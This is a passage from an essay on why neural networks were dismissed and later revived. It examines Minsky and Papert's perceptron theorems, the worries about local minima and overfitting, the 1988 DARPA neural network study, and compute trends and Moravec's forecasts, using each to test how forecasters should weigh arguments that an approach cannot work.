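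Speech researchers changed their minds sooner than vision researchers. Hinton recalled that the speech network his students trained in 2009 did only slightly better than the best existing system, which had taken thirty years to develop. The more perceptive people in speech recognition nevertheless saw how much room it had to improve, and his students went on to work at Microsoft, IBM and Google. At the end of 2011, a forecaster asking about neural networks would have got a much more encouraging answer from speech researchers than from vision researchers. The difference was informative because the speech researchers had seen a recent result on their own problem.

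### Neural networks that stayed in use

Companies kept using neural networks throughout the decline. LeCun's cheque reader was the largest success, and Hinton said in 2012 that networks had also remained widely used for detecting credit card fraud. The abstract from AT&T listed fault prediction and database marketing (picking likely customers from a company's records) among the uses of the learning methods it covered. In 2003 Simard and colleagues were thinking of uses in fax recognition and in handwriting input on Microsoft's Tablet PC. Alexey Ivakhnenko's work hardly figured in the argument. According to *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, he published a way to grow and prune layered networks in 1965, and the method was still popular after 2000.

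A bank loses money when its cheque reader makes mistakes, and it has no reason to care which methods are fashionable at NIPS, so commercial use is a fairly independent check on academic opinion. By 1998, commercial use of neural networks was enough to refute the unqualified claim that they did not work.

The continued use of neural networks to read cheques was only weak evidence that they would become the dominant approach. Bienenstock and Geman had argued in 1994 that success with digits would not carry over to ordinary pictures, and reading more cheques could not test that argument. Businesses also keep old systems running because replacing them is expensive. Psychologists went on using networks too, but they wanted to model how people learn, and a model can do that well and still be useless for recognising speech.

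A new decision to use networks is more informative than the continued use of an old system, particularly when the people deciding know the alternatives well. John Platt, the third author of the Microsoft paper, had invented a widely used method for training SVMs in 1998. In 2003 he and his colleagues recommended convolutional networks for reading documents, after setting a record on a standard set of handwritten digits. It is hard to attribute that recommendation to loyalty to networks, because Platt was an expert on the rival method.

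Simard and colleagues attributed the neglect to the difficulty of programming convolutional networks, which put engineers off, and to researchers' belief that training any network well took "arcane black magic". If they were right, the failures of many researchers who tried networks and gave up reflected inexperience more than flaws in the method. A forecaster in 2003 could not have been sure of this, because a method that works only for a few specialists may be underrated, or the specialists may have spent years adjusting it to one problem. The Microsoft paper is some evidence that networks were underrated, because it reports good results from a simple network with none of the usual tricks.

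A forecaster in 2003 should have treated the commercial use of neural networks as a strong reason to reject the harshest opinions of them and a slight reason to expect a revival.

### The groups that continued

Only a few groups kept working on networks with many layers. In slides from March 2009, LeCun (2009) described convolutional networks as "a rare example of successful supervised deep learning", meaning deep networks that learn from labelled examples. As an advocate of his own invention, he had every reason to cite many examples, but he cited only his own work from 1988 to 2007 and papers by two other groups, from 2004 and 2008.

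The same slides mention Tomaso Poggio, a prominent sceptic who had predicted in the 1980s that networks might fall out of favour as perceptrons had. By 2002 Poggio had kept part of the idea. His group was building its own layered models of vision, though with simpler learning and some features fixed in advance.

Deep networks had struggled for attention even when neural networks were popular. Schmidhuber writes that his group in Munich published many of the basic ideas of modern deep learning in 1990 and 1991, and that few people were interested. He is arguing for his own priority, but the complaint is believable. Hinton has likewise said that people were most disappointed by backpropagation's failure in recurrent networks, which feed their output back into themselves and were one of Schmidhuber's main subjects.

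AT&T and later Microsoft, which both had a use for this work, funded some of it. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported a small programme led by Hinton that included LeCun and Bengio. The survival of these groups was a weak signal, because almost every abandoned approach keeps a few believers. The companies' funding was a slightly stronger one, because an employer who wants a working product will usually stop paying for a method that keeps failing.

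### Hinton's explanation and the reasons people gave at the time

In an online lecture in 2012, Hinton said that the popular account of why researchers gave up on backpropagation was largely wrong. He said the real reasons were that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small.

He also said that researchers had usually started training with weights that were too small, so the error signals faded as they passed back through the layers. If every layer cuts the signal to a tenth, five layers cut it to a hundred-thousandth, and the earliest layers learn almost nothing.

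His figure for data is about right for photographs. Understanding AI reports that Li had built a well-known set of about 9,000 pictures before ImageNet, and that the ImageNet contest used 1.4 million, roughly 155 times as many. His figure is too high for handwritten digits, because Simard and colleagues already had 60,000 training examples, and the contest used only about 23 times as many pictures.

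Hinton's explanation is a participant's account, given after the fact, and it flatters him and his colleagues by implying that they had the right idea all along and only lacked the equipment. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* gives a similar explanation, though the rest of the essay is about what deep learning cannot do, so the view is not confined to Hinton's allies. But that essay also came after the revival. The better test is to compare Hinton's account with the reasons people gave for doubting neural networks before they knew the result.

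| Reason for doubt | Evidence that people held it | What Hinton or LeCun said afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to recognise objects would take unrealistically many examples | Bienenstock and Geman, 1994 | The datasets were indeed too small, but they grew |
| Nobody had a theory of why big networks worked | Jackel and Vapnik's first bet, 1995 | The obstacle was practical, not theoretical |
| Training needed special skill | Simard and colleagues, 2003 | SVMs did need less expertise and gave more repeatable results |
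| Training would get stuck at local minima | A common worry from the 1980s onwards | Bad ones turned out to be rare in large networks |

The last answer in the table is from LeCun, who told *Communications of the ACM* for its article *Neural Net Worth* that experimental results, not theorems, had changed people's minds.

Hinton and his critics agreed about data more than his lecture suggests. Bienenstock and Geman had identified the shortage of data 18 years before he did, and differed from him mainly in thinking it was permanent. Breiman's comment from the same year also anticipates a distinction Hinton drew in 2012. Hinton said that SVMs suited the problems of traditional statistics, which have few measurements and a simple pattern hidden in noise, while networks suited images and speech, which have a great many measurements and a complicated pattern. Breiman had already described network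 researchers as working on complex data with many dimensions and between 10,000 and 10 million examples.

The point about slow computers was also in print before the revival. In 2003 Simard and colleagues suggested that some of the specialised tricks for training networks had arisen only because computers used to be slow. Their machines were about 30 times faster than those used in similar experiments eight years earlier, and they gave this as one possible reason for their better results. They also wrote that the quality of a learned system depended mainly on the size and quality of its training set. Both parts of Hinton's explanation had therefore been published, without the benefit of hindsight, by the 2003 cut-off date.

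Neither Simard and colleagues nor Bienenstock and Geman estimated how much faster computers or how much larger datasets would have to be for neural networks to work on ordinary photographs, and Hinton gave his figures only after both had reached that point. Without such an estimate, a forecaster in 2003 had little reason to give much weight to the argument that networks needed faster computers and more data, because supporters of almost any failing method can say the same.

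## Testing the arguments for dismissal

Critics made five main arguments against neural networks: perceptrons could not compute some simple functions, training would get stuck, big networks would memorise their examples, nobody could explain why networks worked, and success on small problems would not carry over to large ones. All five contain some truth, and some rest on theorems, but people drew conclusions that went well beyond what anyone had proved.

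### What Minsky and Papert proved

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert defined a perceptron as a machine that makes a decision in two stages. First, fixed detectors examine points in a picture, and each sends a 1 or a 0. A single threshold unit then combines these signals and outputs "yes" or "no". Training changes that unit's weights and threshold but not the detectors.

With no limit on its detectors, a perceptron could do any task, because a single detector could do all of it. Minsky and Papert therefore asked what a perceptron can do when each detector reads only a few points. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), they had defined the "order" of a task as the smallest number *k* for which a perceptron can do the task with detectors that each read at most *k* points.

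Their best-known theorem is about parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs are on. Parity on *n* inputs has order *n*, so at least one detector must read every input. Exclusive or is parity on two inputs. If there are three inputs, A, B and C, and every detector reads at most two of them, one detector might read only A and B.

| A and B | Pattern ABC with an odd number on | Pattern ABC with an even number on |
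|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 001 | 000 |
| 0, 1 | 010 | 011 |
| 1, 0 | 100 | 101 |
| 1, 1 | 111 | 110 |

The two patterns in each row differ only in C, so the detector sends the same signal for both. Its signals therefore have the same sum over the four odd patterns as over the four even ones. The same is true of a detector that reads another pair or a single input, and multiplying by weights does not change this. So the machine's totals for the odd patterns must add up to the same number as its totals for the even patterns. But a machine that computes parity must score above the threshold on every odd pattern and no higher than the threshold on every even one, which would make the odd sum larger, so no such machine can exist. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a set of lecture notes, checks the same counting argument by computer for four inputs.

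A detector that reads all three inputs solves the problem, because A + B + C − 2AB − 2AC − 2BC + 4ABC equals 1 when an odd number are on and 0 otherwise. But the number of detectors grows quickly as inputs are added. Minsky and Papert proved that if each detector can only report whether all the inputs in some group are on, like the terms in this formula, parity needs a detector for every possible group. Twenty inputs would require more than a million detectors, and the largest weight in the corresponding formula would be 524,288. *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017) likewise says that a perceptron can perform any classification with enough detectors, but that the number becomes unmanageable.

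They also proved that a perceptron whose detectors each cover only a small area cannot determine whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that a small change at either end joins them, but making both changes leaves two pieces again. For the machine to be right, either change alone must raise its score above the threshold. No detector covers both ends, so making both changes raises the score by the sum of the two increases, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected. Allowing the detectors to read scattered points doesn't help much. On a 100-by-100 grid whose opposite edges join, some detectors would have to read many hundreds of points.

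Papert wrote in 1988 that more than half the book consisted of findings in favour of perceptrons. For example, a perceptron can easily test whether a figure is convex, because it only has to check for two points inside the figure whose midpoint lies outside it.

### The step from one trained layer to many

These theorems apply to machines with one trained layer and restricted detectors. A network with a hidden layer can compute parity with few units. For three inputs, it can use three hidden units with thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, each with a weight of +1 from every input. These units connect to the output unit with weights of +1, −1 and +1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. The output unit's total is then 1 with one input on, 1 − 1 = 0 with two, and 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 with three. The same design handles 20 inputs with 20 hidden units instead of a million detectors. The theorem does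 not rule out this design because each hidden unit is connected to every input.

In 1967 Minsky and Papert discussed machines of this type, which A. Gamba had proposed, and accepted that they solved parity neatly. They thought connectedness would still need an exponentially growing number of units. In 1969 nobody had an efficient way to train a hidden layer. Minsky and Papert doubted that more layers would help, but admitted that this was an intuitive judgement.

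A fair reader at the end of 1969 should have accepted the theorems and given up on single-layer perceptrons for tasks like these. For deeper networks, they should have concluded that suitable weights existed for some tasks and that nobody knew how to find them. That was a good reason to work on something else for a while, but not to expect the problem to stay unsolved. By the end of 1988, researchers had used backpropagation to train hidden units to compute parity on small numbers of inputs. The theorems were still correct, but they no longer applied to the networks people were building.

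### Getting stuck in a local minimum

Everybody agreed that backpropagation could stop at a local minimum. To justify dismissing it, critics also had to show that this happened often and left a high error, and nobody had proved either.

Having many local minima need not be harmful. If two hidden units swap places and keep all their connections, the network still computes the same function. Ten hidden units in a layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, all with the same error. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) cites this symmetry as the reason a network has many local minima of exactly equal error.

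The picture of hills and valleys may also have exaggerated the danger of getting stuck in a local minimum. A map has two dimensions, but the error landscape of a network with 10,000 weights has 10,000. A point is a local minimum only if the error falls in none of the directions around it. At a "saddle point" the error rises in some directions and falls in others, so training can still reduce it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) credits a 1989 paper by Baldi and Hornik with showing that saddle points dominate the landscape of a simplified network with several layers of linear units. The networks people used were not linear, so a reader in the 1990s could take this result only as a hint.

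The better evidence at the time came from experience. Rumelhart and colleagues reported little trouble with local minima in 1985, and Leo Breiman remarked in 1994 that almost nobody working on neural networks seemed to worry about them. This lack of worry could have been complacency, but a sceptic could have checked by training the same network many times from different random starting weights. If bad minima were common, some runs should have ended with a much higher error than others. The cheque reader was also hard to reconcile with the idea that training usually got stuck.

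The SVM's guarantee of finding the single best answer made this worry look more important than it was. The guarantee applies only to the problem as the user sets it up, including the choice of extra coordinates. If those coordinates are poor, even the best boundary will make many mistakes, and a network that finds a good but not optimal solution with better features may make fewer.

Researchers have since found that the worry was partly right about small networks. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* lists several proofs that, under certain assumptions, a network with more weights than it needs has no bad local minima, but it also cites practical problems where they occur. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, worked out exactly where the minima lie when one small network learns to imitate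 another. They found bad minima, but also found that adding units makes the best solutions easier for training to reach.

In 1988 it was reasonable to worry that training would get stuck in local minima, though there was little evidence on the question. By 1998 a fair reader should have considered the problem minor, although nobody could rule it out as the cause of the failures on larger images. Few people would have guessed that using a larger network was part of the solution, because larger networks seem harder to train.

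### More weights than examples

A program overfits when it learns the accidents of its training examples and does badly on new ones. Statisticians had good reason to expect this from a network with more weights than examples, much as a curve with 20 adjustable numbers can pass through 20 points and swing wildly between them. A well-known bound from Vapnik's theory seemed to confirm it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

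true error ≤ training error + √[ ( *h* (ln(2*n*/*h*) + 1) + ln(4/δ) ) / *n* ]

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and *h* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples for which the network can produce every possible labelling. *h* generally grows with the number of weights. If *n* is 60,000, as in the standard set of handwritten digits, and *h* is 10,000, the bound allows the true error to be about 76 percentage points above the training error. If *h* is also 60,000, the allowed gap is about 130 points.

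An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so an upper bound above 100% gives no information about the error and is no reason to expect a high one. A garage's promise that a repair will cost no more than $10,000 does not mean it will cost $10,000. To show that large networks must fail, a critic would need a lower bound, a proof that the error will be at least a certain high level on the kind of data people care about.

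The VC bound is so loose because *h* depends on the network and not on the data, so the bound has to hold even if someone labels the pictures by tossing a coin. A large enough network can memorise those labels perfectly and will then be wrong half the time on new pictures, so the bound must allow for a large gap. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, which first appeared in 2016, describes this experiment on modern networks, which fitted random labels easily. A measure that comes out the same for random labels as for real ones therefore cannot explain why networks do well on real ones. *Use of Learning Theory*, a blog post that defends such theory, acknowledges that worst-case bounds tend to be loose in practice.

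Observers could have noticed this before 2016. Martin and Pittman trained networks on hand-printed letters and digits, and in 1991 they reported only "marginal and inconsistent indications" that restricting a network's capacity helped. In 1997 Peter Bartlett wrote that the VC bounds seemed loose, since networks often succeeded with far fewer examples than weights. He proved a bound in which the number of examples needed depends on the size of the weights, not their number. Ignoring some smaller factors, the number of examples grows as *A* to the power 2*l*, where *A* limits the total size of the weights and *l* is the number of layers. If *A* is 3, this factor is 81 for two layers but 59,049 for five, so Bartlett's result was more reassuring about shallow networks than deep ones.

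In *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (2000), Caruana, Lawrence and Giles reported the clearest experiments from before the revival. They fitted polynomials and networks to 21 noisy points from a smooth curve. A polynomial of order 20 overfitted badly, but a network with 151 weights, about seven times the number of points, did not.

They then trained networks with between 2 and 800 hidden units on seven problems, including NETtalk, robot control and steering a car. The training sets had only 100 to 1,000 examples, while the largest networks had about 100,000 weights. Networks that were too large did worse than smaller ones on only three of the seven problems, and the difference was small. Choosing a network slightly too small hurt performance more than choosing one far too large.

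Caruana and colleagues also found a likely reason. Training starts with small weights, which can express only simple patterns, and it takes many steps to build up large ones. As they trained an 800-unit network on NETtalk, its answers came to resemble those of the best 10-unit network, then the best 25-unit one, then the best 50-unit one. Stopping at the right moment therefore gave much the same result as choosing the right size. On one problem, however, networks trained with a popular, faster alternative to plain backpropagation overfitted much more.

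Cortes and Vapnik's SVM digit classifiers worked in a space with far more dimensions than training examples, without serious overfitting. Anyone who accepted that result had another reason to be wary of dismissing neural networks for having too many weights.

Theorists still disagree about how much of this needs new mathematics. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He prefers older bounds that depend on how simple the learned solution is. One of them, whose basic form he traces to 1984, is roughly

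true error ≤ training error + √[ ( *C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln(1/δ) ) / 2*n* ]

where *C* is the number of bits needed to store the trained network after compression. With 60,000 examples and a network that compresses to 8,000 bits, the gap is at most about 22 points (taking δ as 0.05), however many weights the network had before compression. Wilson's example is a polynomial of high order with a penalty that gets heavier for higher powers. It can describe a complicated curve, but given points on a straight line it chooses the line. In Wilson's tests a 15th-order polynomial of this kind did as well as or better than a simple one and an unpenalised one at every size of training set.

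By 1998, published evidence had refuted the claim that a network with more weights than examples *must* overfit. A fair reader could still have believed that large networks often overfitted and needed care. By 2003, after the experiments of Caruana and colleagues, even that belief gave little reason to avoid large networks. Wilson is right that the mathematics was already available, but the point is a bit unfair to readers of the time, because researchers have only recently used such bounds to obtain useful guarantees for networks with millions or billions of weights.

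### The missing theory

Nobody in the 1990s could explain why large neural networks worked, and Vapnik correctly bet that nobody would by 2000. Critics treated this as a weakness of the method. But lacking a theory can mean either that a method has had no success and theory gives no reason to expect any, or that the method already works and theory cannot explain why.

In a 1995 essay about refereeing papers for NIPS, Breiman recognized that neural networks worked in ways theory had not explained. His questions for theorists included why networks with so many parameters do not overfit, and why backpropagation does not head for a poor local minimum. He was not an uncritical admirer of neural networks, and described a network trained by backpropagation as the field's current panacea. But he also noted the conference's growing emphasis on mathematical theory, and said that such theory was not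 critical to the development of machine learning.

Breiman asked why two predicted failures had not happened. His questions were useful evidence for a forecaster in 1998, since he was a leading statistician with no stake in neural networks. If a method keeps doing better than theory guarantees, the theory has probably left out something that matters. This does not show how successful the method will become, and Breiman did not predict that neural networks would dominate the field.

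Neural networks took over speech and image recognition, and then nearly all of AI, without a complete theory of why they work. Simon and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that researchers still have no unified framework that explains why or how neural networks succeed, that people still train them with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. They argue that a theory is now emerging, and point to simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly and to quantities that become predictable as networks grow.

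Some of the newer theory would not have helped a forecaster much. One approach replaces a network with an approximation that is linear in its weights, which makes training exactly solvable. But the approximation cannot learn new features, so it often overestimates how many examples a real network needs. If someone had worked out this approach in 1998, it might have discouraged people further.

The lack of a sound theory of neural networks should have changed a forecaster's view very little in either direction. After the revival, when a speaker compared machine learning to alchemy, LeCun replied that useful inventions have almost always come before the theory behind them. He cited the telescope, which preceded optics, and the steam engine, which preceded thermodynamics. But his examples are all successes, and many failed methods, including alchemy, also lacked a sound theory. The lack of theory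 did make forecasting harder, because people might have used a good theory to work out how large a network they needed.

### Toy problems

The claim that small successes would fail to scale was the best of the five arguments in 1988, although no theorem supported it. Minsky and Papert had written in 1969 that perceptrons usually did well on very simple problems but deteriorated rapidly on harder ones, and that making them larger or running them longer seldom helped much. They were describing the machines of the 1960s, which could train only one layer. In 1988 they applied the same warning to backpropagation, when nobody yet had much evidence about whether it would scale.

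The little evidence available looked bad for neural networks. Papert noted that a network had needed 2,232 presentations of examples to learn exclusive or, which is parity on two inputs. Parity on four inputs took 45,200. Doubling the number of inputs had multiplied the training by about 20. If each further doubling did the same, eight inputs would take more than 900,000 presentations and sixteen more than 18 million.

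But two results from different networks don't establish a trend, and parity is an unusual task. Changing any single input changes the answer, whereas changing one pixel in a photograph of a dog almost never changes what it shows, so a method could be very bad at parity and still be good at recognising dogs.

Papert thought people should assume that a new kind of network might suffer from the same hidden costs as the perceptron until someone showed that it did not. This strict standard of proof is sensible for a mathematician deciding what to assert, but a forecaster has to put a probability on the outcome before there is a proof, and cannot treat "not yet shown to scale" as "will not scale".

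A few critics gave a reason why larger machines would not help. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, concluded that the networks of the time were "largely inadequate" for difficult problems in perception, whatever hardware they ran on. Their title refers to a standard result, which splits a program's expected squared error into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

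Bias is the error that remains, even on average, because the program cannot represent the right answer. Variance is the error that comes from the particular examples the program saw. A flexible program has low bias but high variance, and without more examples the usual way to reduce the variance is to build in knowledge of the problem. "Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma" therefore argued that the main challenge was how to represent the problem, and that learning was secondary.

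The equation is correct, and convolution is a good example of built-in knowledge that helped. But variance also falls as the number of examples grows. The argument ruled out faster computers as a solution only if training sets stayed small, and faster computers make it practical to train on large ones. Two of the three authors wrote in 1994 about what was possible with "realistic" training sets, so their conclusion depended on a forecast about data that did not follow from the mathematics.

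At the end of 1988, a fair reader should have taken the scaling argument seriously and perhaps expected it to prove right. Ten years later, the cheque reader had shown that the argument was wrong for digits, but the failures on larger images still supported it. By the end of 2011, a network had beaten people at recognising photographed traffic signs, so it was hard to argue that the method worked only on toy problems. It was still possible that networks would fail when they had to distinguish a thousand kinds of object.

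### A test for arguments that something cannot work

A forecaster can ask two questions about any argument for dismissing an approach. Does it rule out the result, or does it only fail to explain how the result could happen? Does it apply to the version of the approach that people would build with more money, data, computing power or time to find better methods?

| Argument | Does it forbid the result? | Does it cover the larger version? |
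|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons cannot compute parity or connectedness | Yes, for one trained layer with restricted detectors | No. A trained hidden layer escapes the parity theorem |
| Training will stick in poor local minima | No. It shows only that this can happen | No. Extra units often make good solutions easier to reach |
| More weights than examples means overfitting | No. A loose upper bound does not predict a high error | Partly. The bound applies, but becomes uninformative |
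| Nobody knows why networks work | No | No. It makes no prediction about size |
| Toy successes will not scale | No, but early results gave some support | Yes, as a conjecture that only larger experiments could test |

The second question is harder because a forecaster has to imagine a machine that nobody has built. In 1969 the "larger version" meant a network with trained hidden layers, and building one required a method that few people knew about until 1986. Supporters can also misuse the question by claiming that any failure would disappear with enough resources. They should have to name the resource, estimate how much more of it they need and say when they expect to have it.

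An argument that rules out the result and also applies to the larger version deserves nearly full weight. The parity theorem still deserves that weight against any proposal for a perceptron with one trained layer and restricted detectors. When an argument fails on both counts, the forecaster has one less reason to expect failure, but that isn't evidence that the approach will succeed. For neural networks, that evidence had to come from elsewhere, such as signs that the computers they needed were on the way.

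## Reading the trend in computing power

Compute, the amount of calculation available or used, is one of the easiest indicators to follow because computer makers publish speeds and prices. By the 1980s, both had been improving at a fairly steady rate for decades. But to forecast the progress of neural networks from that trend, an observer also has to know how much compute they need. In 1988, an American government study offered a scale for measuring the gap between the compute available and the compute needed.

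### The DARPA study

According to Garfinkel (1988), in *Computers you can train work somewhat like a brain*, the inquiry behind MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) ran from October 1987 to February 1988 and cost $700,000. Its director was Bernard Widrow, whose group had turned to other work in the 1960s. Its panels heard about 250 presentations. Many members were leading advocates of neural networks, but Tomaso Poggio sat on one panel and Marvin Minsky spoke at a workshop. The physicist Richard Feynman asked the panels what good neural networks were, how anyone knew that, and what other techniques could do the same job. The final report is dated March 1989, but a synopsis came out in July 1988 and the full study that November, so a forecaster at the 1988 cut-off date could have read it.

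The panels measured speed in "interconnects per second". An interconnect is one weighted connection between two units, and a computer simulating a network does one multiplication and one addition for each. The same measure works roughly for animals. The panels estimated that the human cortex has 10^11 neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections in all, and assumed that each connection operates 100 times a second, for a total of 10^16 interconnects per second.

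| Machine or animal | Interconnects per second |
|---|---|
| IBM PC/AT | 25,000 |
| VAX minicomputer | 100,000 |
| Sun 3 workstation | 250,000 |
| Connection Machine, with 64,000 processors | 13 million |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer | 50 million |
| MX-1/16, an experimental machine (projected) | 120 million |
| Fly | 10^9 |
| Human | 10^16 |

MIT Lincoln Laboratory estimated that the machines of the day could process roughly 10^7 interconnects per second, a hundredth of a fly's capacity and a billionth of a person's. Researchers using the slower machines spent a lot of time waiting. One group used a VAX to run a network with 17 million connections, which filled in the outline of a tank partly hidden by trees. At 100,000 interconnects per second, a single pass through the network takes nearly three minutes.

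The panels expected proposed technologies to reach about 10^12 interconnects per second within five or six years. These technologies included chips made of gallium arsenide (a faster semiconductor than silicon) and optical systems that would store weights in holograms. To get from 10^7 to 10^12 in that time, speed would have to double about every four months.

The panels were much more modest about what the networks would do. Of the 77 applications they reviewed, only four had been put into use: a program that judged loan applications, a monitor for a light-bulb production line, a speech recogniser with a 100-word vocabulary, and a device that stabilised voice signals on long-distance telephone lines. The telephone device, perhaps the most successful commercially, consisted of a single neuron. The panels thought it highly unlikely that neural networks would replace expert systems or conventional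 data processing, and expected them to "find a niche". Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who commissioned the study, wrote in the foreword that networks would be the next major advance in computing, but described this as his personal view.

The panels concluded that slow hardware was holding back important applications, and warned that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness". Yet their chart showed that existing applications needed far less speed and memory than existing machines could provide. The panels attributed this gap to a lack of funding, which had kept most of the work on cheap personal computers. They may have been right, but their explanation also means that the 77 applications were poor evidence of how much extra speed would help.

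The $33 million that DARPA granted after the study may have been more generous than Olazaran's history suggests. Olazaran spreads the money over 28 months, but the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) and Garfinkel, both from the month of the announcement, give 17. If they are right, DARPA was providing about $23 million a year, nearly half of the $49 million a year its advisers had proposed. The first use of the money listed in The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* is a comparison of neural networks with statistical classifiers on speed, accuracy and cost, which was more or less what Feynman had asked for.

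The programme ran for eight years. Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA’s Role in Machine Learning*, write that its tests on speech, sonar and target recognition showed the "clear superiority" of neural networks. Joshua Alspector had sat on one of the study's panels, so he is hardly neutral. Researchers were losing interest in networks within a few years of the programme's end.

### Thirty doublings

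Anyone with the study could work out when machines would match the human figure. Going from 10^7 to 10^16 is a billionfold increase in speed, or about 30 doublings, so the date depends on how long each doubling takes. The table starts from 10^7 at the beginning of 1988.

| Speed doubles every | Fly (10^9) | The panels' projection (10^12) | Human (10^16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1995 | 2005 | 2018 |
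| 18 months | 1998 | 2013 | 2033 |
| 24 months | 2001 | 2021 | 2048 |

Past transistor prices gave some guidance on which row to use. In 1974 Hans Moravec, a roboticist who later became known for forecasts of this kind, charted those prices. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the price of a transistor had fallen a hundredfold each decade, from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. At that rate, the number of transistors a dollar could buy doubled every 18 months. A forecaster in 1988 had good reason to trust that rate more than a doubling every four months, because past prices supported the slower rate, while the faster one relied on devices that were still in laboratories.

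Even with the rate fixed, the date is quite uncertain. At 18 months per doubling, each tenfold increase in speed takes five years. Someone willing to spend 100 times as much on a machine could therefore have it ten years earlier, provided that many processors could share the work efficiently. The date also depends on the starting machine, since the Cray was 2,000 times as fast as the PC/AT, a difference of about 16 years. A sensible forecaster in 1988 would have concluded that human-scale speed would probably arrive between the 2010s and the 2050s.

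The middle row reaches 10^12 in about 2013, a year after a neural network won the ImageNet contest. The closeness of these dates is a coincidence, because the panels never identified 10^12 as the speed at which networks would beat other methods. It was as far ahead as they thought they could see. The only large figure with a specific meaning was the human one, and a forecaster who waited for computers to reach it would have expected the revival much too late.

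### The machines that arrived

For about two years, the fastest hardware kept up with the panels' schedule. *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer* (Witbrock and Zagha, December 1989) reported training the text-to-speech network NETtalk at 900 million connections per second, almost the rate for a fly. The machine was an experimental IBM supercomputer with 566 processors, so the result showed what a large budget could buy, not that the typical researcher's computer had become 90 times faster.

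Computers took longer to reach the speed that the panels expected by 1993 or 1994. According to Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), the most powerful experimental supercomputers in 1998 could do a few trillion instructions per second. Since each interconnect takes at least two operations, those machines could do roughly 10^12 interconnects per second. They cost tens of millions of dollars each, and their owners needed them for physical simulations.

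The panels also backed the wrong technologies. DARPA helped pay for special neural network chips, and Intel built its own, but ordinary digital chips improved so quickly that they overtook the special ones, as Alspector and Dietterich recount. Many people had expected the opposite. Garfinkel reported in 1988 that networks with tens of thousands of neurons would need hardware designed for the purpose. In a February 1989 article reprinted in Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Scott Fahlman pointed out that building a chip for one network could take two or three years, whereas simulating networks on digital machines let researchers look for the best design first. In that time, ordinary chips would also have become about three or four times faster.

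The long-run trend held up much better than the list of technologies. Dan Hammerstrom, who designed one of the neural network chips of that period, writes in a note within Alspector and Dietterich's article that graphics chips had reached 10 trillion operations per second by 2020. At two operations per interconnect, that is 5 × 10^12 interconnects per second, or 500,000 times the study's round figure for 1988. Speed therefore doubled 19 times in 32 years, or once every 20 months. The comparison is rough because chips run real programs more slowly than their advertised speeds. If the same rate continued, a single chip would reach 10^16 interconnects per second near the end of the 2030s. But 2,000 of the 2020 chips together would already have reached that speed, so a rich laboratory could get there close to the earliest date in the table, about 20 years before a person with one computer.

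Hammerstrom also wrote in 2020 that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was ending. Designers were responding with more specialised chips. Google had built one for neural networks, and around 40 start-ups were working on others. Specialised neural network chips, which had failed in the 1990s, were practical again, partly because general-purpose chips were no longer improving fast enough to make a special design obsolete before it was finished.

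### Moravec's argument

Moravec believed that computing power determines how soon intelligent machines arrive. He reached this view in the early 1970s, when he found that a mainframe could not do even simple three-dimensional vision nearly fast enough for a robot. His adviser, John McCarthy, a founder of symbolic AI, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

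To find out how much power a machine would need, Moravec looked for a part of the nervous system that does a job programmers have also done, and chose the retina. Moravec reasons as follows:

- The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the scene.
- It does this about ten times a second, so it makes ten million detections a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
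- The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so matching it takes about 10^14 instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

Moravec changed his estimates and dates several times. The figures below come mostly from his 2004 account, which is a recollection but includes the forecasts that failed.

| Forecast made | Needed to match the brain | Kind of machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
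| 1974 | 10^12 operations a second | A million linked microprocessors, built in a project on the scale of Apollo | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | About the same | One supercomputer | In about 20 years |
| 1988 | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The first two forecasts depended on somebody paying for an enormous machine, and nobody did. The later ones only needed prices to keep falling. Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain grew tenfold. That would normally have delayed the date by five years, but prices had begun to fall faster in the 1990s. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to have enough power in the 2020s. This was a good forecast of hardware. The graphics chips of 2020 were a tenth as fast as he thought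 necessary, a gap that would close in about five years at the usual rate.

Moravec expected intelligence to come some time after the hardware. His *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050 as the date by which robots with computers of that power would start to rival people. A forecaster who used his hardware date as a date for human-level AI would therefore have misread him.

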